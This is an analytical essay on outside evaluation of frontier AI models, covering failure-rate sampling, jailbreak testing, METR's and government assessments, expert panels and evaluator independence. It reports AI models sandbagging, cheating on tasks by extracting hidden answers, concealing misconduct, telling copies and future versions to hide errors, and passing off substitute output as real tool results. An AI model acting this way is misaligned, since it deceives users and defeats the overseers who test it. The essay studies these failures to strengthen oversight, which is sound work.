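Developers can measure rare failures in ordinary use better than outsiders can, because they have the conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, replaced the last answer with one from the new model, and had software label the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. At that rate, an assessor who sampled 300 turns would have a 97% chance of seeing no violations, and would need about 35,000 turns for a 95% chance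 of seeing at least one. For rare failures like these, assessors would probably learn more by checking how the developer drew and labelled its sample than by collecting a small one of their own.

### Why attackers need a different measure

The rule of three applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Attackers' requests are different because attackers choose them to cause failures, dropping what the model refuses and keeping what works. Their attempts also aren't independent, since they learn from each refusal and can reuse and share any method that works. A model might refuse every one of a million ordinary dangerous requests and still fail almost every time against someone with a universal jailbreak.

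Even an attacker who learned nothing from failed attempts would eventually get through a safeguard with a small failure rate.300 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, and at that rate someone who sent 300 similar requests would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more useful measure of a safeguard is the time, skill and computing power needed to defeat it, and the number of alerts the attacker sets off along the way. OpenAI keeps its jailbreak tests separate from its estimates of ordinary use. The jailbreak tests use attack strategies that adapt during a conversation, and OpenAI reports the worst case instead of the average. It also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few outside assessors could match that, but they can still think of attacks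 the automated search doesn't try, which is the main reason to let them choose their own methods.

Effort is harder to report honestly than a failure rate. "Two experts failed in 40 hours" means little unless readers know what the experts had to work with. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that assessments disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Reports on safeguard tests should also state which protections were on. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the testers faced the same obstacles as a real attacker.

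### What deeper access can find

Tests that rely on prompts can show only the minimum a model can do, because a better prompt may exist. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that assessors should therefore have more than black-box access. Che and colleagues (2025) later studied model tampering, in which assessors change a model's weights or internal states instead of only its inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites that work and a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities and behaviours that prompting misses. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Expanding External Access* and the 2024 paper, so the first doesn't independently support the second.

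Tampering with a model, for example by fine-tuning it, can reveal abilities that its test scores miss. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to hard biology questions whenever it detects a test, and scores 20%. An assessor fine-tunes it on 50 correct answers, and it then scores 65% on other questions. Fifty answers could hardly have taught it that much biology, so it probably had most of the ability already. To check, the assessor could fine-tune a weaker model on the same 50 answers. If the weaker model gained only three points, teaching would explain very little of the first model's gain.

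A fine-tuned score can exaggerate what the public could get from a released closed model with good safeguards, because they can't tamper with the model. But a developer that wants to know whether the model has a dangerous ability at all should prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, because someone may later find a prompt that brings it out. This concern about exaggeration doesn't apply to models whose weights are public or that customers can fine-tune. *Expanding External Access* gives the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's cloud service. The larger uncertainty is whether the advantage is as great for the most capable closed models, since the evidence comes from open ones.

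Access to a model's chain of thought is less invasive, and assessors have used it on closed models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes research in which METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it had used the clue. This suggests that a model would struggle to hide a complicated plan from someone reading its reasoning. The result is less reassuring about simple deceptions that need no written reasoning, such as deliberately choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

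Apollo's work on GPT-5 shows the value and limits of access to a model's reasoning. Apollo could read the reasoning, although OpenAI restricted how much it could request. Apollo found that deceptive reasoning preceded GPT-5's deceptive actions, which makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. It also found that the model often wrote about what a typical test looks like or what the grader wants. According to OpenAI, the model did so less often in the runs where it acted deceptively.

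That could mean GPT-5 behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, in which case the 4% figure is too low. Or the scenarios that tempt a model to deceive may look less like tests. The reasoning text alone can't show which explanation is right, because Apollo observed the model's test awareness and its deception without changing either. OpenAI rightly describes this evidence as correlational. With white-box access, an assessor could try to suppress the internal signs that the model recognises a test and see whether it deceives more often.

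Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so in its chain of thought. Anthropic reported the second pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. Fewer written mentions of being tested are therefore not good evidence that a model recognises tests less often, and the chain of thought becomes less useful for detecting that recognition.

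### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR had three weeks before GPT-5's release in August 2025 to evaluate whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, deceive or sabotage its developers, or keep itself running outside anyone's control. METR could read the model's reasoning in some tests, and OpenAI supplied all the main background information METR asked for.

METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The estimate for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes, which is inside that interval, so the tests alone don't firmly establish how much better GPT-5 was. METR's conclusion didn't depend on the size of that improvement, because even at 4 hours 30 minutes, the model seemed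 far from able to make AI researchers ten times as fast, the level METR was worried about.

METR also had to consider whether GPT-5 was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to read GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of this. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the sandbagging rate below about 0.4% if the monitor caught every case, or below about 0.8% if it caught only half. According to METR's progress report, automated review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, so the method could detect some kinds of misconduct, though cheating may be easier to spot than deliberate failure. People who read the transcripts also found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach in response.

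METR therefore relied partly on what OpenAI told it. It drew up an assurance checklist of facts that had to be true for its results to be trustworthy. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance. METR thought these answers made its results more credible, though it could not verify them. A specific false statement would expose a company to more trouble than silence would, and employees would know it was false. The checklist also shows that a robustness test may need some of the same information as a confirmation.

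METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely and would probably remain so after some further development. It added that a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these, and that testing models closer to the danger level would require stronger methods, perhaps including fine-tuning.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with more access, including the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). It still didn't get a time horizon estimate it trusted.

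METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On its standard agent software, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

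| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the tasks without taking shortcuts, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the interval came to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

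More access did not fix this, because METR already knew about the cheating. It lacked an honest attempt at the same tasks, and reading the model's reasoning couldn't supply one. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions and tasks with fewer loopholes might have produced better data, though both take time. Fine-tuning the model to attempt tasks honestly might also have helped, but METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning. The case is therefore evidence that reduced safeguards and the chain of thought are sometimes not enough, but it is weak evidence about what grey-box access would have achieved.

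METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers. It also doesn't independently support OpenAI's stronger claim that the model is below High, the level under Critical, because METR's conclusion would still be true if the model had reached High.

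METR also argued that the model's open misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, so it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound for similar kinds of misbehaviour but weaker for a model that hides its intentions well, because catching poorly hidden misbehaviour is little evidence of how much well-hidden misbehaviour a monitor misses. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR accepts that testing a model before release can't show whether monitoring would catch a model that has learned to evade it, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

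OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says they had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Government tests of safeguards

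UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI early versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also let the testers switch off selected protections, and it disabled the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and UK AISI tested again.

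The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and how it trained its filters. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed configuration mistakes that testing each part alone could have missed.

Much of this access goes beyond testing safeguards "as the public will use them". The extra access is useful because if three filters run in sequence and the first stops every attack, testers learn nothing about the other two until someone switches the first one off. But a successful attack under these conditions doesn't show that a real attacker could do the same. OpenAI points out that ordinary attackers wouldn't have its internal information and would risk losing their accounts. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and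 set off many alerts. That finding is more informative about the released product than the number of vulnerabilities, because it measures the effort an attacker would need.

Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI a similar range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected models, for work on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it also shared safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and its filters' scores for each conversation. The helpful-only versions let testers judge more precisely how harmful an answer was. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to rebuild part of its safeguards because a narrower fix would have left similar weaknesses.

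CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system, and later tested the released version. It found two weaknesses that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of receiving the report.

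These accounts come mostly from the companies whose products the governments tested, and those companies had reason to stress successful repairs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, refers readers to the companies' own posts for the security improvements. Neither post includes the number of hours each attack took, and the only success rate in either is the 50% for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The specific flaws the companies admit to are still credible, since a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own product.

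UK AISI says its testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help developers improve their security. The second purpose is partly supplementation, and it complicates the first. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger during their work together. UK AISI was well placed to know, but it was also judging improvements it had helped to make. It would be better for the final verdict to come from testers who had not worked on the improvements, even though they would know the system less well.

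Outside assessors may also be unable to test the final version of a product. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was better.

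OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It bases this on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break the model. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. These reruns are a sensible precaution against old weaknesses coming back, but they don't measure how long a skilled team would need to find a new one. Outside testers could establish that only by attacking the final version.

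## Supplying expertise the developer lacks

An outside expert might explain how an attack would unfold, write a test, or judge whether a model's answers would work in practice. The Frontier Model Forum sees this as a way for developers to get specialist knowledge without keeping a large permanent team for every possible risk.

Outside experts can have a lot of influence even though the developer writes the conclusion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes how the company worked with biosecurity specialists to identify ways someone might misuse the model. OpenAI's High threshold concerned novices who might create and use known biological threats. The specialists also identified a danger that the model could directly help people who were already experts, and OpenAI added protections against this before release. A team that tested only for help to novices could have missed this danger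 even if it ran every test perfectly.

### Missing knowledge and missing time

A developer that lacks specialist knowledge needs different outside assessors from one that only lacks staff. Suppose a developer has a detailed marking guide and 1,200 answers to biology questions to grade before a release. At ten minutes per answer, the grading takes 200 hours. Five temporary graders could finish in a week, and the developer could re-mark 60 answers to check whether the graders had followed the guide. The graders need training in the developer's procedure and access to the systems its own staff use, but they don't need to know more biology than the guide contains.

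Adding graders won't fix mistakes in a grading guide if nobody at the developer knows whether the guide is right. The developer needs someone who has done the laboratory work, and a second expert to check the first. OpenAI took this approach with TroubleshootingBench. According to its *GPT-5* system card, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and planted realistic errors in them. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 took the test. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for its models.

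In a group of 12, the scores of one or two people largely determine the 80th percentile, so recruiting slightly stronger or weaker experts would have moved the threshold even with the same model. Choosing the experts is therefore part of designing the test, and the developer should report how it found them.

### What the experts need to see

| Help the developer wants | Who can give it | What they need |
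|---|---|---|
| An account of how an attack would unfold | People who know the field and past attacks | A description of what the product can do; often no model |
| Test questions and marking guides | People with hands-on experience | The attack routes that matter, and sample answers |
| A judgement of the model's help on realistic tasks | The same people, with technical support | A helpful-only model with the product's tools |
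| Extra staff | Trained testers or graders | The developer's procedure and systems |

This work usually doesn't require access to a model's weights or activations. A virologist who is judging only a laboratory protocol doesn't need them or the developer's full argument for releasing the model.

Experts need context about the threat they are assessing. When SecureBio tested GPT-5, it matched parts of its work to OpenAI's internal kill-chain analysis, which sets out the steps an attacker would have to complete. An expert without such a list might spend hours on a step that any attacker could manage without AI. In its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum also notes that helping someone build a weapon and helping someone steal one require different tests.

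An expert who helps set a threshold needs to know what will happen when a model crosses it. The same expert might reasonably suggest 50% if crossing it leads to more testing and 70% if it stops a release.

### Why knowledge of the field can matter more than skill with models

Developers already employ many people who are good at getting models to perform, so an outsider with that skill adds less than one who understands the danger being assessed. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific on biology questions because the firm had experience with dangerous agents in a national security setting. Only people who have tried the relevant procedure themselves know the answers to some of the questions, so someone whose only skill was writing prompts couldn't have written them.

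Knowledge of the field also helps when a model appears to succeed. SecureBio asked ChatGPT Agent to generate protein sequences with a biological design tool. The agent couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. An engineer reading the log might have noticed the switch, but judging whether the substitute sequences were any good would take a biologist.

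These experts still need technical support. Partway through SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT Agent stopped running long sequences of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the affected questions fell below those of the older o3 model. SecureBio tests models professionally and recognised that the product had apparently changed, but a virologist with only an afternoon to spare might have reported that the model was weak.

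The Forum advises assessment teams to work closely with the staff who handle a model's later training, because those staff know how to get the best performance from it. Visiting specialists need the same help, ideally from an engineer who can fix tools, suggest better prompts and rerun failed tasks. Anthropic kept in daily contact with government testers of its safeguards during critical phases. Daily contact would be excessive for a small panel, but an expert with only a few hours still needs quick help when a tool breaks.

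### OpenAI's biology panels

To assess ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited seven experts with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. Some tasks required the model to act, such as downloading genomes or using design tools, while others required knowledge, such as finding a protocol or working out why an experiment had failed. The experts then scored the model in a survey on how well it did these tasks and how much it would likely help users with different levels of skill. They also compared it with other models and resources they knew.

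The average success rating was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. On the knowledge tasks, the model performed at about the level of a subject expert. It did worse on tasks that required it to act. OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches might be the cause, so these scores may understate what the model could do with reliable tools.

The 7.7 does not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, because a model could score well on tasks that the person could have finished with a search engine. The experts' judgements about who would benefit are more informative. They expected the largest gains for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and the judgement to spot wrong details, since the model's errors could waste months of work and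 thousands of dollars even for semi-experienced people. The panel thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

OpenAI also brought in specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, to test whether the model could help design new biological threats. The specialists wrote the scenarios and judged the results against OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none of the model's attempts as Critical and found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

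OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability, as it later did with GPT-5. It reasoned that a series of small improvements might together have crossed the threshold. The seven experts' findings are compatible with that decision but don't show how much OpenAI relied on them.

### Can an expert judge what a novice could do?

Experts who have taught beginners know where beginners tend to fail. But experts ask better questions and may correct a model's small mistakes without noticing, so they can overestimate how useful its answers would be to a beginner. They can also underestimate the model's usefulness, because a person who needed years to learn a technique may find it hard to believe that a novice could get far in a week.

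OpenAI ran a separate test with actual novices, mostly contractors with backgrounds in science and technology but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about biological threats, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On abrin, a plant toxin, people with the agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On anthrax, people with the agent averaged 36.9% and those without it 37.8%.

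OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which it had chosen in advance as a large effect. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Failing to find an effect is usually weak evidence that there isn't one, but p-values this high count against a large effect, because the same test run in the other direction would give about 0.05 and 0.01. A smaller benefit remains possible. The abrin scores differ by 5.8 points, and combining the two reported margins of error gives a margin for the difference of:

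√(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0 percentage points

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 15 points.

The quizzes can't show whether the panel was right about novices, because the novices used a version of the product with safeguards and the panel used one without them. An hour is also too short to test the panel's main worry, a novice who persists. OpenAI expects that causing serious harm would take weeks or months of repeated use.

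Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task. Scale Labs, SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley studied novices doing complex biosecurity tasks on a computer. Novices with AI consistently did better than those limited to internet search, and on several benchmarks they did better than trained experts. An expert who assumed that the need for years of training would hold novices back would have been wrong. In a randomised laboratory trial, however, mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest benefit and did not substantially increase how often they completed complex procedures. That supports the panel's view that practical skill still mattered, although newer models may help more.

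A developer could test its experts' judgement by asking them to predict novices' scores before a trial that uses the same version of the model. If a panel predicts 40% and the novices score 60%, the developer has reason to raise the panel's next estimate. Until it has a record of such comparisons, it should follow the Forum's suggestion of adding a safety margin to expert judgement where direct evidence is limited.

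### When the knowledge is classified

The Forum considers outside help particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack both the data and the expertise. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic has worked on nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. In such work, the agency can't tell uncleared staff which secrets would make an answer dangerous, and the developer may be unable to share the private customer conversations that would show what people actually ask.

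To get around this, the government can write an unclassified list of warning signs, and the developer can use it to build a filter. Government specialists can then test the filter on secret questions. If it catches 180 out of 200, the developer learns that the filter misses 10% of the questions but not which ones, so the developer doesn't know what to fix. The specialists could write unclassified questions that the filter misses for similar reasons, if doing so wouldn't reveal anything secret. They could also run a helpful-only model on a government system and report only the kinds of task on which it gave dangerous help.

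A developer that brings in outside expertise can usually get a second opinion on the advice. When the advice rests on classified information, however, the developer may have to accept a verdict without the reasons, and the public has to trust both the developer and its adviser. A second team with the necessary clearance should therefore check the advice where possible. Firms whose staff have national security experience, such as Gryphon Scientific, can help with unclassified questions, but they can't disclose classified information either.

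### Faculty's work with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the planned work as evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended), and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

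Anthropic already does all of these kinds of testing, so a large part of what Faculty adds may be staff time. Anthropic also wants Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI, which could help in designing realistic tests. For example, someone who has installed AI agents in a hospital might know that staff share one account, which would make it harder to trace an agent's actions to a person. But this knowledge wouldn't qualify anyone to judge how much an AI could help someone work with a pathogen.

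The purpose of the partnership is still unclear. Anthropic calls it independent evaluation, while Accenture describes a team that will work alongside Anthropic's internal teams. Both descriptions could be accurate if some people help build tests and others check Anthropic's claims, but the companies have not publicly divided the work this way. Anthropic acknowledges that many details of how embedded evaluators will operate are still undecided.

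The announcement described access comparable to an employee's. But in mid-October, CNA reported that among Anthropic's outside evaluators only METR had that level of access, and that the other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Limited access may be enough if Faculty is supplying test designs or staff, but Faculty will need much more if it is supposed to verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

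Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Under an earlier agreement, the two companies planned to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture to design products that use Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture would probably not meet that condition, which would matter most if Faculty gave public verdicts.

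Accenture's deal with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Seeing several companies' tests would help Faculty notice what one of them had left out, though know-how could also leak between clients.

### One assessor in two roles

The most serious objection to supplementation is that a developer can later present the help as independent verification. In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI calls its account of biological threats "externally validated". Outside experts had helped refine that account over several rounds, so at least some of the people validating it had also helped write it. Readers may take such work as a check without asking who did what. In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI's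 handling of ChatGPT Agent and listed its extensive outside red teaming under "External Validation". Red teaming tests a developer's claims by attacking its safeguards, but the same heading could easily cover advice that does not test them.

In the assessment of ChatGPT Agent, SecureBio helped review the threat model, supplied 350 virology questions for OpenAI's own tests, and assessed the agent separately. Its position at Anthropic may be similar. According to *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary of the organisation's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, it helped develop several of the biological tests. SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a later Anthropic risk report. If that chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work.

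None of this means that SecureBio is biased, and its findings on ChatGPT Agent were not especially flattering. It concluded that the agent had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The bigger problem is shared blind spots. Suppose any one expert group has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. Two groups whose mistakes are unrelated have a 4% chance of both overlooking it. If one group designs the test and then checks it, the chance may stay close to 20%, however honest its staff are. In practice, a second group would help less than these figures suggest, because experts read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, but it would still help.

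There are good reasons to let specialists who helped write a test also do later testing. They already know the threat model and the product, so they will probably find practical faults faster than a newcomer. Specialists are also scarce, so a rule that barred advisers from all later testing could leave some developers with nobody competent to do it.

An assessor could assign separate teams to the two roles. This is fairly cheap, and it means nobody has to criticise questions they wrote. It gives less protection if the teams trained together or report to the same manager, and both teams still depend on the same client.

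Disclosing who did what is easier still, and developers should always do it. A careful reader can reconstruct SecureBio's roles from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent card, though the information is scattered across a long document. For *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a model for biological research, OpenAI says it worked with industry experts to "design and evaluate" the model on a series of benchmarks. Readers can't tell from that phrase alone whether the people who wrote the tests also judged the results. A short table listing each organisation, what it built and what it checked would make this clear. But disclosure only warns readers about a shared blind spot, and doesn't help anyone find the dangers missed because of it.

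Using a different assessor gives the best protection. California's AB 1405 will require this in the audits it covers if the first assessor materially designed what the auditor would examine. The new assessor needn't repeat all the work. For a biology test, a second group of experts could spend a few days reading the questions and marking guide, add some questions of its own, and see whether the model's score changes. A developer should pay for this when a test helps to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For an early test that only guides the developer's own research, naming the experts who helped is probably enough.

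## Employee-level access when the question is left open

The scope of an assessor's access depends on what the assessor is looking for, which has to be decided first. An assessor whose access fits one stated question is poorly equipped to find a problem nobody has asked about. The developer usually helps write the question and may overlook the same problem.

Suppose an assessor is checking whether a monitor catches agents that break rules, and notices that alerts fell from 40 a week to three after a software update. Either the agents improved or the update broke the monitor. The assessor asks for the record of the update, which mentions an engineer's test. The record of that test refers to a staff discussion about ignoring a noisy type of alert. Nobody could have listed these records in advance, because each became relevant only when the assessor had read the one before. An employee could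 read all three in an afternoon. If the developer takes five working days to approve each request, the assessor needs three weeks, and the developer knows from the first request where the assessor is looking.

### Where narrow assessments may miss dangers

The case for wider access also depends on three claims about where dangers arise.

Some problems appear before release, which is why Apollo Research argues for assessing models during training. Testing only the final version assumes that it would reveal any scheming, but training could teach a model to hide it. For example, an early version might write openly that it will conceal a mistake. If training then penalises such remarks, the final version may still conceal mistakes without saying so. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain, and argues that even a plausible chance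 of this is reason enough to make such assessments an established practice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported a worrying pattern from training, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user.

Another claim is that some dangers come from how a company works. Testing a model can't show whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts or whether a test environment is really closed. The attack on Hugging Face supports both claims, since it began in an OpenAI test environment that failed to contain the models. An assessor hired to measure the models' hacking ability could have measured it accurately and still had no reason to inspect the environment.

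It is less clear that employee-level access would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had that access and didn't prevent it. An outsider would have needed something more, such as a different idea of what could go wrong or less reason to assume the environment was sound.

The third claim is about evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, records of its ordinary work inside the company are better evidence of what it tends to do than its test results. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluations to be hard to game, especially for loss of control, and points out that agents which choose their own strategies are harder to predict. Internal records help with this, but if a model never had an opportunity to sabotage anything, a clean record is little evidence of what it would do with one.

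All three claims support starting the assessment earlier and looking beyond the model. They don't show that the question should be left open, because a developer could commission a narrow assessment of each danger, for example to check whether a model deceived its users during training. The trail of records in the example is a better argument for an open question, because an assessor can follow it only if they are free to change direction.

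### Security, volume and distance

Developers worry most about leaked secrets. According to CNA, before Anthropic and METR reached their agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. Information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, so the two sides can't settle the matter by sorting documents into "commercial" and "safety".

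Employee-level access breaks the rule of granting only necessary access, but the added risk may be modest. The developer already trusts its own risk staff with the same material, and a few vetted outsiders on company computers add little to the number of people who could leak it. These outsiders could still carry know-how to competitors.

The amount of material is a more practical difficulty, as the Hugging Face investigators found. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up. This is only his opinion, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If a company's staff produce 2,000 relevant documents and messages a day and each assessor can read 100, a team of six can read 30% of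 them, with no time left for tests.

Employees don't read everything either. They manage because they know which material matters for their work, and assessors with open access similarly need some questions to start from. A larger team would also help, if enough qualified people exist.

Assessors' loss of distance from the developer is harder to fix by hiring. Assessors who spend months in a developer's offices depend on its staff for explanations and favours, and may come to share the staff's assumptions. They may also soften criticism of people they see every day. METR has described similar pressures in work where it had less access.

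### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers companies rather than particular models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies had released. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how staff used and monitored AI.

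METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. All the companies received a draft of that report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it. METR had less freedom in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could leave the exercise without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about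 risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected both the design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution. But readers lose something when METR avoids comparisons, because a regulator or customer may mainly want to know which company is doing worse.

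### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company went further. Anthropic doesn't publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets outsiders see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

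Because of these exclusions, even employee-level access doesn't suit every question. An assessor who wants to know how often customers get past Anthropic's filters would need customer conversations, which METR's team can't see. A much narrower assessment with strong privacy protections could suit that question better.

Anthropic's scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
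| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessor can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

In the third tier, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

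The scheme gives assessors more freedom to publish as they get more access, which is odd because access and freedom to publish serve different purposes. First-tier assessors have fewer secrets to leak, yet only they need permission to publish. Their findings may matter just as much to the public. The restriction also conflicts with Anthropic's list of what evaluators need, which includes expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The first tier makes more sense as a trial period. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

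### OpenAI's four agreements

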